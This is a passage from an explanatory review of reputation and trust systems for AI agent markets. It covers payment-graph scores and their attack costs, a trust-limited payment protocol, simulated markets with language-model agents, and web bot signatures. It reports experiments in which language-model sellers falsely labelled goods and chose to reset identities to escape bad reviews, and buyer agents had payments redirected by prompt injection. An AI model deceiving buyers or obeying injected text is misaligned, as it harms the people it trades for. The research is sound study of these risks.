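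An attacker who owns Z could invent a thousand buyers and have each pay Z a million dollars, but Z's score would not change, because no path leads from the publisher's agent to these buyers. To create one, an invented buyer has to pay P, and this money leaves the attacker's control. Ramji and colleagues prove that if an attacker pays *m* dollars to the providers a buyer already uses, the attacker's own provider can score at most *m* for that buyer, regardless of how many identities the attacker has. Every path to the attacker's provider passes through one of these payments, so the flow cannot exceed their total.

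The proof assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, since such a payment would reflect real service. It also counts everything the attacker pays P as a loss, although an attacker that has a use for P's service loses less. A rival cannot lower Z's score directly, because payments only add to a score.

### Three versions of the score

The plain maximum-flow score often produces ties. Suppose a third buyer, Y, has paid P and Z $16 each. X and Y could now together carry 20 units to Z, but the publisher's agent has paid P only $10, so Z's score is 10. Any other provider with enough customers in common with P would also score 10. In the tests, 78 per cent of buyers had ties of this kind. Anduin therefore has two relaxed versions of the score.

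| Version | How it treats the $10 pipe from the publisher's agent to P | Z's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | X and Y share it | 10 |
| Summation | X and Y each get a copy, so X carries 4 and Y carries 10 | 14 |
| Amplified | X and Y pool their two copies into one pipe of $20, so X carries 4 and Y carries 16 | 20 |

The relaxed versions distinguish better between providers, but they lack one of maximum flow's two limits on scores. Under maximum flow, no provider can score more than the buyer's own past spending, here $10, no matter how much an attacker spends. Under the summation and amplified scores, the only limit is what the attacker pays to the buyer's known providers.

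The ceiling matters most if the attacker already owns one of those providers. Ramji and colleagues assume this never happens, but an attacker could become one by selling the publisher's agent something genuine for $10. If the attacker owns P, the attacker's invented buyers can pay P any amount without losing the money. Maximum flow would still limit Z's score to 10. Under either relaxed version, a thousand invented buyers could raise it to 10,000 or more at the cost of the transaction fees.

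### What an attack on Anduin would cost

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March to August 2026. The payments were worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. The tests use scores calculated on 21 June from the previous 90 days of payments. The researchers then looked for buyers who, in the next 30 days, paid a provider that was new to them but already had at least two customers. Of 136,646 buyers, 813 qualified.

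They checked whether the provider each of these buyers chose was first on that buyer's list, which had 381 candidates on average. They also added a false provider to the data and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to move it up the lists of all 813 buyers.

| Score | Buyers whose choice was first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-5 place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
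| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The paper's headline figure is that manipulation costs 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending. That is the cost of taking first place under the amplified score, $8,259, compared with the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. A place in the top five costs 4 per cent of the buyers' total, and a place in the top 25 costs 1.3 per cent.

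The claim that Anduin is 23 times harder to manipulate comes from comparing the same $8,259 with the $358 an attacker needs when the score is the number of customers in common. That count is a form of *collaborative filtering*, the method behind many shopping recommendations. It ignores how much each customer paid, so an attacker can manipulate it with many tiny payments. Getting into the top five costs an attacker 12 times as much under the amplified score as under the simpler one, and getting into the top 25 costs 11 times as much.

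The amplified score probably costs the most to beat because it also raises the scores of honest leaders. In the example, an attacker could tie with Z under maximum flow by paying P $10, but would need to pay more than $20 to overtake Z under the amplified score.

The total for all 813 buyers overstates the cost of attacking the richest ones. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could get first place on its list for about $290, or 2.3 per cent of that spending, under any of the three versions. The attack would make a profit if the buyer kept spending at the same rate and the attacker diverted 3 per cent of that spending to a worthless service for three months. A payment to a popular provider also creates paths from all of its other customers, so one payment can help deceive many buyers.

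Transaction fees may make some attacks cheaper still. In these tests, the score credits each payment with its price plus a fee of 1.7 cents, the average across blockchains. But Ling and colleagues estimate that the fee on Base is only about 0.26 cents, and the facilitator may cover it. If a known provider charges 0.1 cents, an attacker on Base could gain 1.8 cents of score for at most 0.36 cents. Ramji and colleagues report that the size of the fee hardly affects their results, but they assume that the attacker pays the same fee that the score credits. Leaving fees out of the score would stop attackers from getting credit for fees they haven't paid, and would lower the share of correct first choices only from 22.8 to 22.5 per cent.

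### Does the score find good providers?

Anduin predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting common customers does, so its advantage is that it costs more to manipulate. The paper's summary gives a slightly higher success rate, 23.6 per cent, next to the attack cost of 20 per cent, but that rate comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each buyer's payments, and the attack costs were not calculated for it. That version would probably be cheaper to attack. An honest buyer's $100 counts as about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and an attacker could match this with 49 accounts paying ten cents each, or $4.90 plus fees.

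A correct prediction also does not mean that the buyer chose well, because a payment does not show whether the work was any good. A buyer who received a useless translation has paid just as much as a satisfied one, and the seller then becomes one of that buyer's known providers, from which Anduin calculates later recommendations.

Repeat purchases are better evidence, since a cheated buyer is unlikely to return, but in 51 per cent of the buyer–provider pairs the buyer paid only once. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified score ranked the right provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers, the best result in the study. They left this version out of the attack tests because an attacker would mainly need to wait, and they had no way to assign a monetary cost to waiting.

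Some of the correct predictions may not reflect real choices by buyers. The researchers removed payments from an account to itself, but not payments between accounts with the same owner, which Ling and colleagues found to be common. If an owner's accounts all pay the owner's old service and then its new one, Anduin would predict the switch correctly without measuring quality. The candidate lists also include every kind of service, so a buyer that needs a translator might find a popular weather service at the top.

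All of the paper's authors did the work at Circle, the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle would benefit if agents needed a history of such payments before others would trust them. Anyone can check the proofs, but Circle's interest is a good reason to want an independent test of the claims about usefulness.

### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

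Anduin ranks providers but does not limit how much a buyer sends to the one at the top. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose a payment protocol that does. It represents trust as an amount of money that one agent is willing to risk on another, and refuses any payment larger than the trust that connects the buyer to the seller. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The buyer's software looks for one or more paths to the seller that have enough unused trust between them.
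2. A smart contract checks the paths, sends the money to the seller and reserves the same amount of trust on every link it used.
3. The buyer reports on the result. After a good report, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth the amount of the payment. A neutral report only frees the trust, and a bad one permanently deletes it from every link on the path.
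4. If the buyer does not report before a deadline, the contract treats the result as neutral.

AgentValve's reservation, which comes from Bazaar, prevents a fraud that Post and colleagues observed on eBay. Some sellers built up a good record, took many orders at once, and disappeared before the first complaints arrived. With the reservation, each open order uses up some of the seller's trust, so the seller soon cannot accept more orders.

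Zhang and colleagues prove that at any moment, honest agents together cannot lose more than the total trust they have placed directly in the attacker's agents. Suppose two honest agents each trust an attacker's agent with $10. The attacker can invent 10,000 more agents that trust each other with $1,000 each, but the honest agents still have at most $20 at risk. The protocol limits how much an attacker can take before the buyers' reports take effect, but it does not return stolen money.

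Attackers can also act as buyers and leave false complaints, which delete trust from the links between honest agents. To reach those links, they first have to pay honest sellers and report good results. Zhang and colleagues show that each dollar paid this way can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, where *H* is the longest path the protocol allows. If paths can have ten links, the limit is nine dollars. But the proof counts the full payments, so if a seller refunds the attacker, the same damage may cost much less.

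These guarantees depend on a few *TrustRoots*, agents that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. They provide the first links in the network, much as pre-trusted peers provide the first trust in EigenTrust. A new seller can buy initial trust from a TrustRoot, within the TrustRoot's budget, for a non-refundable fee of the same size. If a seller pays $10 and then cheats a buyer of $10, it gains nothing. But after a few honest jobs, buyers' good reports will have raised the seller's trust above the amount it paid for, and cheating can be profitable again.

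Another assumption is that honest buyers notice bad work and report it before the deadline. If a buyer finds a mistake in a translation months later, the contract will already have freed the seller's trust, and the seller can cheat again. The limit applies to the money at risk at one moment, so total losses over a year could be many times larger. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to find mistakes, but it would tie up trust for longer. Malicious buyers could make this worse by reserving trust, waiting for the deadline and then reserving it again.

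### AgentValve in a sparse market

To test the protocol, Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from payments made between January and August 2026 by owners of agents registered under ERC-8004 on Ethereum. They found 12,527 payments between 1,055 owners and treated all of them as successful. When they added up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simple policies that based spending on the total number or value of good reports, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities. The result confirms that the software behaves as proved, but it is little evidence of AgentValve's advantage over real alternatives, because a policy with any fixed spending limit would also have done better than these two.

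The tests of how many honest payments AgentValve would allow are more informative. Only 1.8 per cent of the possible buyer–seller pairs had any path between them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 payments from these connected pairs, none larger than about $12. With paths of up to ten links, AgentValve allowed 50 of them. It would have refused another 44 whatever the limit on path length, because the network did not contain enough trust. If the sample is representative, AgentValve would have allowed a first payment of this size in fewer than 1 per cent of all possible pairs.

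Shorter paths would reduce the damage from false complaints but block more honest payments. With a limit of six links instead of ten, the maximum damage per dollar falls from nine dollars to five, and the share of sampled payments allowed falls from 50 to 41 per cent. The network also depended heavily on a few links. Deleting the most important one cut off 12 per cent of the connected pairs, and deleting the top 50 cut off half.

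In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, nearly all payments went through. This suggests the protocol could work in a mature market, but those links were random and evenly spread, while real buyers may buy mostly from a few large sellers. On Ethereum, even the simplest payment, over a single direct link, costs 4 to 21 cents in fees, and the buyer's report costs extra. These fees are reasonable for a $40 translation but too high for the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

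### Newcomers and privacy

Ramji and colleagues suggest that buyers with no history start with a curated allow-list. A single purchase is then enough to produce some recommendations. A new provider has no score for a buyer until it receives a payment from another customer of a provider the buyer has paid. Buyers with a short history may see few candidates, especially since different services rarely share customers. Among the 40 largest x402 recipients in Ling and colleagues' data, the typical pair had no payers in common.

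Both systems also depend on public payment records. Anyone who can connect an account to a company can see which suppliers it pays, how often and how much. Attackers can use the same records to find the buyers who spend the most and the providers they would have to pay to reach those buyers. A company could hide its relationships by opening a new account for each supplier, but Anduin would treat each account as a separate buyer with almost no history.

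## Laboratory games and markets: do ratings keep language-model agents honest?

Payment records show which sellers buyers chose, but not how the sellers would have behaved under other rules. Researchers can study this in simulated games and markets, where they set the rules and know who lied. Since 2025, several groups have run such experiments with language-model agents.

### Reputation as a reason to cooperate

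The simplest of these experiments use the *donation game*, in which one agent, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that another agent gains a larger amount *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. But a third agent that knows about the donation may later reward the donor, which game theorists call *indirect reciprocity*.

Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1998 that indirect reciprocity can last only if the chance *q* of knowing a partner's record is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the donor gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, and everyone helps partners with a good or unknown record but refuses known cheats. Over one turn in each role, a cooperator gives up 1 and receives 3, for a gain of 2. A cheat gives up nothing and receives 3 whenever the donor doesn't know its record, for an average gain of 3(1 − *q*). Cheating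 therefore earns less than cooperating only if *q* is above one third. A cheat that whitewashes its record is unknown to everyone, so it always receives 3.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a related condition on how much agents value the future. In their version, each agent alternates between the two roles and always gets a new partner. An agent that refuses to donate saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round, when it is the recipient. If agents value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, cooperation can be stable as long as γ*b* is at least *c*. With the same costs and benefits, γ must be at least one third.

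The game must also have no known last round. If it has one, nobody has a reason to donate in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect their reputation in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Other agents must also find out what the donor did. Zhu and colleagues show that public gossip from the recipient can be enough, even when nobody else sees the donor's choice. But their proof shows only that cooperation is one possible stable outcome. Never donating is another, because no single agent can gain by starting to donate if all the others ignore the gossip and never donate.

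The definition of bad conduct also matters. Under the simplest rule, *image scoring*, every refusal to help damages an agent's reputation, even a refusal to help a known cheat. More elaborate rules take the partner's reputation into account, but they require observers to agree on who the cheats are. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Hilbe and colleagues that eight well-known rules for judging agents that give or refuse help can become unstable when information is private and noisy. The same instability could affect any system in which agents keep separate scores and count refusals as misconduct.

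### Language models that gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents find the cooperative outcome by themselves. They used eight models and instructed each agent to pursue its own interest. After each donation or refusal, the recipient could broadcast a comment about the donor in one of five graded tones, and later donors could read all the comments.

For comparison, the researchers ran the game without gossip. A purely self-interested agent should never donate in this version, and agents on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8 per cent of the time and those on GPT-4o mini 36 per cent, even though they had no reputation to protect. Without this baseline, researchers could easily mistake such generosity for an effect of reputation.

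Agents cooperated more with gossip in all three types of test, which included donation games and a simulated market. They gradually stopped helping persistent cheats, and compared gossip with their own experience to filter out false reports. Simple good-or-bad labels did not fully replace written comments.

Models trained for reasoning cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them later and refused when it would not. Chat models often cooperated even when it was against their interest. If this pattern holds for newer models, reputation systems will matter more as agents get better at reasoning, because fewer agents will cooperate without an incentive.

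The text that language models learn from is full of gossip and its consequences, so these agents did not have to invent the idea of reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a stricter test, in which neural networks start from random settings and can send only a single number with no agreed meaning. They learn only from their payoffs in the donation game.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, combined gossip with the freedom to choose partners. In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of every partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and a second assessment of how others probably see the agent itself. Satisfied or dissatisfied agents can share their opinion with others. Each agent then decides which connections to keep, and these determine whom it is likely to meet again.

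The researchers tested RepuNet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing scheme and an investment game. Agents without it exploited each other until cooperation collapsed, but cooperation lasted in all three settings when they used it. Cooperative agents then formed close groups that cut off the exploiters. Removing any one component of RepuNet reduced cooperation.

RepuNet prompts agents to assess their partners, consider their own standing and review their connections. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use a reputation system when prompted at every step, but not that they would do so in an ordinary market. Zhu and colleagues also object that Ren and colleagues included altruistic agents from the start, so some of the cooperation may not have depended on reputation.

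Ren and colleagues found that their agents, unlike people, preferred to share praise rather than criticism. Downvotes were also scarce on Moltbook, although many other things could explain that. If language models are generally reluctant to criticise, a marketplace that relies on agents to report bad service will miss much of it.

### A market where sellers can lie

A buyer often learns a product's quality only after paying for it, whereas the recipient in a donation game knows at once whether the donor helped. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the buyer's problem in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. All ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current agents may behave differently.

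In each round, a seller could spend up to $18 on production and label each item as high or low quality, truthfully or not. Buyers saw the label, the price, which was fixed for each label, and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $4 | $2 |
| Price | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |
| Deposit, if the seller offers one | $8 | $2 |

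In one version of the market, ratings were the only safeguard. In the other, sellers could also back a label with a deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a truth warrant. A buyer who received lower quality than the label promised could pay $1 to challenge the seller, and would then receive the deposit. The seller's profit on an item is

Π = *P*(advertised quality) − *C*(true quality) − δ*E*(advertised quality),

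where *P* is the price, *C* the production cost and *E* the deposit. The value of δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the label and 0 otherwise.

An honest high-quality sale earns the seller 8 − 4 = $4. Selling a low-quality item as high quality earns 8 − 2 = $6, but if the seller has posted a deposit and the buyer successfully challenges the sale, the seller ends up with 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2. A cheated buyer loses $4 if the seller posted no deposit. After a successful challenge, the buyer instead gains 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3, almost as much as the $4 gain from an honest sale.

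This works even if only some cheated buyers challenge. If buyers challenge false labels with probability *p*, a false label backed by a deposit earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 earned honestly when *p* exceeds one quarter.

The averages from five runs of each version were:

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality items sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
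| Low-quality items sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With deposits, the share of sales with false labels fell from 12.8 to 3.0 per cent. Buyers' gains nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third.

Greater honesty explains only part of this improvement. Judging by the number of items sold, sellers in the ratings-only market left 36 per cent of their production budget unspent, compared with 8 per cent in the market with deposits. It is unclear why. Sellers could use a turn to wipe their ratings instead of listing goods, and did so about 11 times per run in one set of ratings-only runs, but that would account for less than a third of the unspent money.

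### Deposits that nobody lost

The published totals include no forfeited deposits. In the market with deposits, sellers earned $84.0 per run from the 14.0 falsely labelled items, or exactly $6 each, which is the profit on an unpunished lie. The buyers' total also includes no compensation. Unless the simulation failed to record forfeits, either the cheating sellers put down no deposit for these items or the buyers never challenged them.

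Lei and colleagues point out that a profit-maximising seller would leave the deposit off a false label, because buyers bought everything on offer anyway. The drop in sellers' lying is harder to explain. Nobody lost a deposit, so sellers knew about the penalty only from their instructions. In the market with deposits, these included several extra lines about misleading labels and what they could cost. Mentioning a penalty may have been enough to make GPT-4o more honest, whether or not it calculated the expected profit.

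The experiment is also a poor test of ratings, because buyers had more than enough money for the goods on offer and every item sold regardless of the seller's rating. Bad ratings therefore did not reduce sellers' income, although sellers had been told that a higher rating might attract more buyers. A seller interested only in profit would have spent its whole budget on nine falsely labelled items to earn $54 a round, instead of making four honestly labelled, high-quality ones to earn $16. The GPT-4o sellers were mostly honest anyway, which is stronger evidence about the model's behaviour than about the effect of ratings.

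Cheating in the ratings-only market varied greatly between experiments. Sellers falsely labelled 45.8 items per run in the main comparison but 131.6 in a separate experiment on their intentions. In three further tests, Lei and colleagues tried to create a motive for fraud by showing sellers messages about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt, but sellers lied about only 7.4 to 9.8 items per run.

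Sellers could talk to each other in these three tests, and the paper contradicts itself on whether they could in the main comparison. Because the baselines differ so much, the drop from 45.8 to 14.0 is weak evidence of how much deposits help. The evidence that deposits help at all is stronger, because false labels were rarer with deposits in all four comparisons, though during the price war they fell only from 9.8 to 8.0.

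In the experiment on intentions, sellers answered questions about five weaknesses of reputation systems. Every seller said it would switch to low quality in the last round if the market was about to delete its reputation. In 63.4 per cent of answers, sellers chose to reset their identity to get rid of bad reviews, and in 43.4 per cent they chose to exploit the first rounds, before buyers had any ratings.

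These were forced choices between one honest and one dishonest option. In the question about resets, all sellers were told that their own fraud had earned them many bad reviews, whether or not this was true. The answers show that GPT-4o recognises these opportunities when somebody points them out, but they are weaker evidence that it would look for them.

In theory, deposits should make more difference when buyers assume that unbacked claims are false. Such buyers won't pay $8 for an item whose claim has no deposit behind it, so without deposits only low-quality goods sell and each seller earns $9 a round. A deposit costs an honest seller nothing, because the market returns it, but costs a liar $8. Buyers can therefore believe a claim backed by a deposit, and an honest seller earns $16 a round from four such items.

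This calculation assumes that sellers have separate money for deposits. If the $18 budget had to cover deposits too, a seller could afford only one backed high-quality item, at $12 including the deposit, and three low-quality ones with the remaining $6. Its profit would be $7, less than the $9 from selling only low-quality goods. Honest sellers with little capital would then have no reason to offer high quality.

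### A penalty based only on complaints

TruthMarketTwin's software has access to the true quality of each item and resolves every challenge correctly and immediately. A real marketplace would need somebody to inspect the goods, and even the buyer may never find out whether a claim such as "organic" was true.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, therefore designed a penalty based only on customers' complaints. They tested it on merchant agents that wrote product listings based on the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. The agents saw competing merchants' listings and some of a product's true attributes, and could add further claims. The researchers checked these claims against the full product record, which was not available to the simulated marketplace.

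Even when merchants were instructed to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the attributes they added under competitive pressure were false. Yang and colleagues then tried six wordings of the instruction, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. The only one that helped much was a warning that lies would damage the merchant's reputation. When merchants were under pressure to win at all costs, this warning reduced the false share to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the share was still 81 per cent for Gemma 3 and 72 per cent for Llama 3.3.

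A marketplace could lower a merchant's reputation in proportion to complaints, but some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so this would punish honest merchants too. Yang and colleagues' rule, CARP, ignores complaints up to a threshold τ:

penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the merchant's current reputation (from 0 to 1), and *c* sets the overall severity. The factor 1 + λ*r* increases the penalty for merchants with a good reputation, on the assumption that customers who trust a merchant notice fewer of its lies.

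In the main simulation, the threshold τ is 7.5 per cent and λ is 3.6. Mistaken complaints alone produce a complaint rate of about 5 per cent, so an honest merchant normally stays below the threshold and incurs no penalty. If 17.5 per cent of customers complain, the excess over τ is 0.10, and the penalty is 0.10*c* for a merchant with a reputation of 0 and 0.46*c* for one with a reputation of 1.

The marketplace can estimate the threshold from the lowest complaint rates it sees, if enough merchants are nearly honest. It cannot estimate λ this way, because it never learns which customers failed to notice a lie. The value of 3.6 follows from the researchers' assumptions about how trusting customers are.

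Honest merchants kept all their sales with CARP, 89 per cent without the threshold, and 96 per cent with a Beta reputation score. CARP also gave customers the best results on all four models. However, in all these comparisons merchants also received a second intervention, SPARC, a note that appears when a merchant's score has fallen. The note reminds the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider any behaviour that may have harmed them, but doesn't mention honesty.

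The penalty by itself barely changed what merchants wrote. They lost sales but apparently did not connect the loss with their false claims. When merchants received the SPARC note and kept it in memory, the share of added attributes that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. Without memory, merchants started making false claims again whenever their reputation recovered. A neutral note of the same length as the SPARC note had no effect.

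Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since merchants cut back on lying only when it lost them sales. But in the experiment behind these figures, no group received the SPARC note without an actual loss of reputation, so the note's hint that something the merchant did had backfired could alone explain the drop. When the researchers showed a version of the note in every round, even merchants whose reputation never fell became honest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to compliance.

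A marketplace would also have difficulty using SPARC, because it doesn't control the instructions of the merchants' agents. It can send a merchant a warning, but a merchant that profits from false claims can have its software remove the warning. CARP can still protect customers without the warning by sending fewer of them to merchants with many complaints.

The simulation includes mistaken complaints but no malicious ones. To lower a competitor's score, rivals need only push its complaint rate 2.5 percentage points above the usual level, where the penalty begins. Each further complaint then does up to 4.6 times as much damage to a merchant at the top of the scale as to one at the bottom. This heavier penalty stops trusted merchants from lying with little damage to their scores, but it also makes them the best targets for false complaints.

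Merchants can also exploit the threshold by keeping their lying just below it. When Yang and colleagues told agents to try this, the agents lied far too much and lost their reputation, but still misled 24 to 35 per cent of customers. A perfectly calculating merchant would mislead only 2.3 per cent. More capable cheats would do less harm in this respect, although the share they could mislead while staying below the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

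### Buyers and false claims

Yang and colleagues also tested language models as buyers by showing them two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the false listing had one invented feature, Gemma 3 chose it 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 95 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 almost always.

This may be reasonable, since a buyer with no reason to doubt either listing should prefer the product with more useful features. The buyers lacked information about who was likely to be lying, which a reputation score is supposed to provide.

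*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested buyers in a fuller market. A customer's agent gets a request, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The order is worth nothing to the customer if it lacks any required item or amenity.

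The market has no ratings from other customers. Businesses describe themselves, and in some experiments the researchers added one type of manipulation to these descriptions: fake credentials, invented reviews and popularity figures, scare stories about competitors, or a weaker or stronger form of prompt injection.

| Buyer's model | Fake credentials, fake reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
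|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect of the stronger form, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially after fake credentials or reviews | Often redirected all payments |
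| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake credentials or reviews | Often redirected all payments |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to pay anyone, so its low payments to manipulators don't show that it resisted manipulation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ enough from one another that newer models need their own tests.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the fake awards and reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, but GPT-4.1 mini and the same Gemini model nearly always chose the false listing in Yang and colleagues' study. The type of lie probably explains much of the difference. The fake awards and reviews had nothing to do with what the customer had ordered, so an agent could ignore them and compare menus and prices. Yang and colleagues' merchants lied about the product itself. Agents that ignore irrelevant praise may still need ratings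 or inspections to protect them from false claims about a product.

### The first offer wins

The strongest bias in Magentic Marketplace was towards the first offer to arrive, which all models preferred and accepted in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions, and so did GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was the least biased. In a market for building contractors, it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

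Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete on response speed instead of price and quality. However, the related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a search list used three identical businesses. If the offers in the test behind this warning were also equally good, accepting the first one did the customer no harm. It would still be a bad strategy in a market where offers differ.

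There is some evidence that longer search results harm customers. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses when the list was longer, and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

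A good rating cannot help a seller whose offer the buyer never considers, so with buyers like these, ratings could affect the outcome mainly by determining which sellers an agent contacts. The order of search results had almost no effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these models could evidently consider several options that arrived together. A marketplace might therefore reduce the bias by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them at once.

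### From simulations to real markets

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on the agents' instructions. Lei and colleagues told sellers that their only objective was to maximise profit. Few companies would give a sales agent only that instruction, and also mentioning legal liability or repeat customers might lead to fewer lies. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 43 to 93 per cent of added attributes were false under the same competitive pressure, depending on the model and the wording of the appeal to honesty.

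The simulated markets were also short, and TruthMarketTwin's sellers knew that trading would stop after ten rounds. Zhu and colleagues prove that reputation gives purely self-interested agents no reason to cooperate in a game with a known end, so in this respect the simulation was a harder test of ratings than a permanent marketplace would be. But individual sellers leave permanent marketplaces too. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that negative feedback on eBay rose by 44 per cent before sellers left the site. A marketplace can use a deposit to punish a lie in a seller's last sale if it holds the money until the buyer has had time to complain.

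TruthMarketTwin uses GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers, so it cannot show what happens when a capable seller meets a weaker buyer. The differences between models in Magentic Marketplace suggest that this mismatch matters a good deal. If a company's sales agent can tell which model a customer's agent runs on, it can make false claims only to agents whose models accept them. Average ratings would then hide the deception, because buyers with better agents would report honest service.

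An earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which language-model sellers dealt with human buyers, provides some evidence that deposits also work outside all-agent markets. Lei and colleagues report that the sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and that deposits reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. Mehta co-wrote both studies, so a replication by another group would add more than another run of the same design.

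The market simulations also made it easy to collect honest feedback. Every rating in TruthMarketTwin came from a buyer who had paid for the item, knew its true quality and had been told to rate honestly. Yang and colleagues' complaints came from simulated customers, none of whom were rivals. In the ERC-8004 registry, by contrast, about 99 per cent of ratings had no evidence of a payment or task behind them. Agents that respond sensibly to accurate ratings could still make bad choices with ratings like these.

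## Allow-lists on the web: verified bots and signed agents

Ratings take time to collect, but a website has a fraction of a second to decide whether to serve a visitor it has never seen. Many sites therefore use allow-lists for automated visitors, often ones kept by Cloudflare, a company whose servers filter traffic on its way to websites. Cloudflare keeps a list of *verified bots*, such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines, and has added a category for *signed agents*. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that a crawler works for the company that runs it, while an agent looking for a cheap flight works for the user who gave it the task.

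Sites cannot list every human visitor, so most admit anyone who appears to be a person with a browser and apply the allow-list only to visitors they recognise as automated. An agent that a site would refuse if it identified itself may therefore get in by posing as a person.

### Names, addresses and signatures

The weakest evidence of a visitor's identity is its *user-agent string*, a short text that browsers and bots send with each request to identify themselves. For example, the program that the AI search company Perplexity uses to fetch pages when answering users' questions identifies itself as "Perplexity-User/1.0". A site can look up this name on its allow-list, but the programmer chooses the text, so any program can send Perplexity's name or imitate an ordinary Chrome browser.

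Many sites also publish a robots.txt file listing which pages each named bot may fetch. Obeying the file is voluntary, so a bot that ignores it can still get the page unless the site blocks the bot in some other way.

A network address is better evidence. The site sends its reply to the address the request came from, so a program that fakes another company's address will normally not receive the page. Bot operators publish their address ranges, so a site can check that a visitor calling itself Perplexity-User comes from one of Perplexity's addresses. However, agents with many different owners may share one cloud service's addresses, and an agent that runs in a user's own browser has the user's address.

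A cryptographic signature on each request is the strongest of the three. The main method is Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes it in a draft standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for developers, follows drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The process has five steps:

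1. The agent's operator generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a file at a standard address on its own website. It signs this file too, which shows that it holds the private key.
3. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key. It also adds a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the domain where the site can find the directory, such as chatgpt.com.
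4. The site gets the public key from the directory, or from a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site looks for the domain on its allow-list and decides whether to admit the agent.

The signature comes with a creation time, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a value the agent uses only once. In the sample OpenAI request in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, the signature expires after an hour. Someone who copied the request could send it again within that hour, but a site that stores recent nonces would detect the repeat. If the signed parts include the site's domain, the copy is also useless at other sites.

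| What the site may want to know | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which domain published the key behind this request? | Yes |
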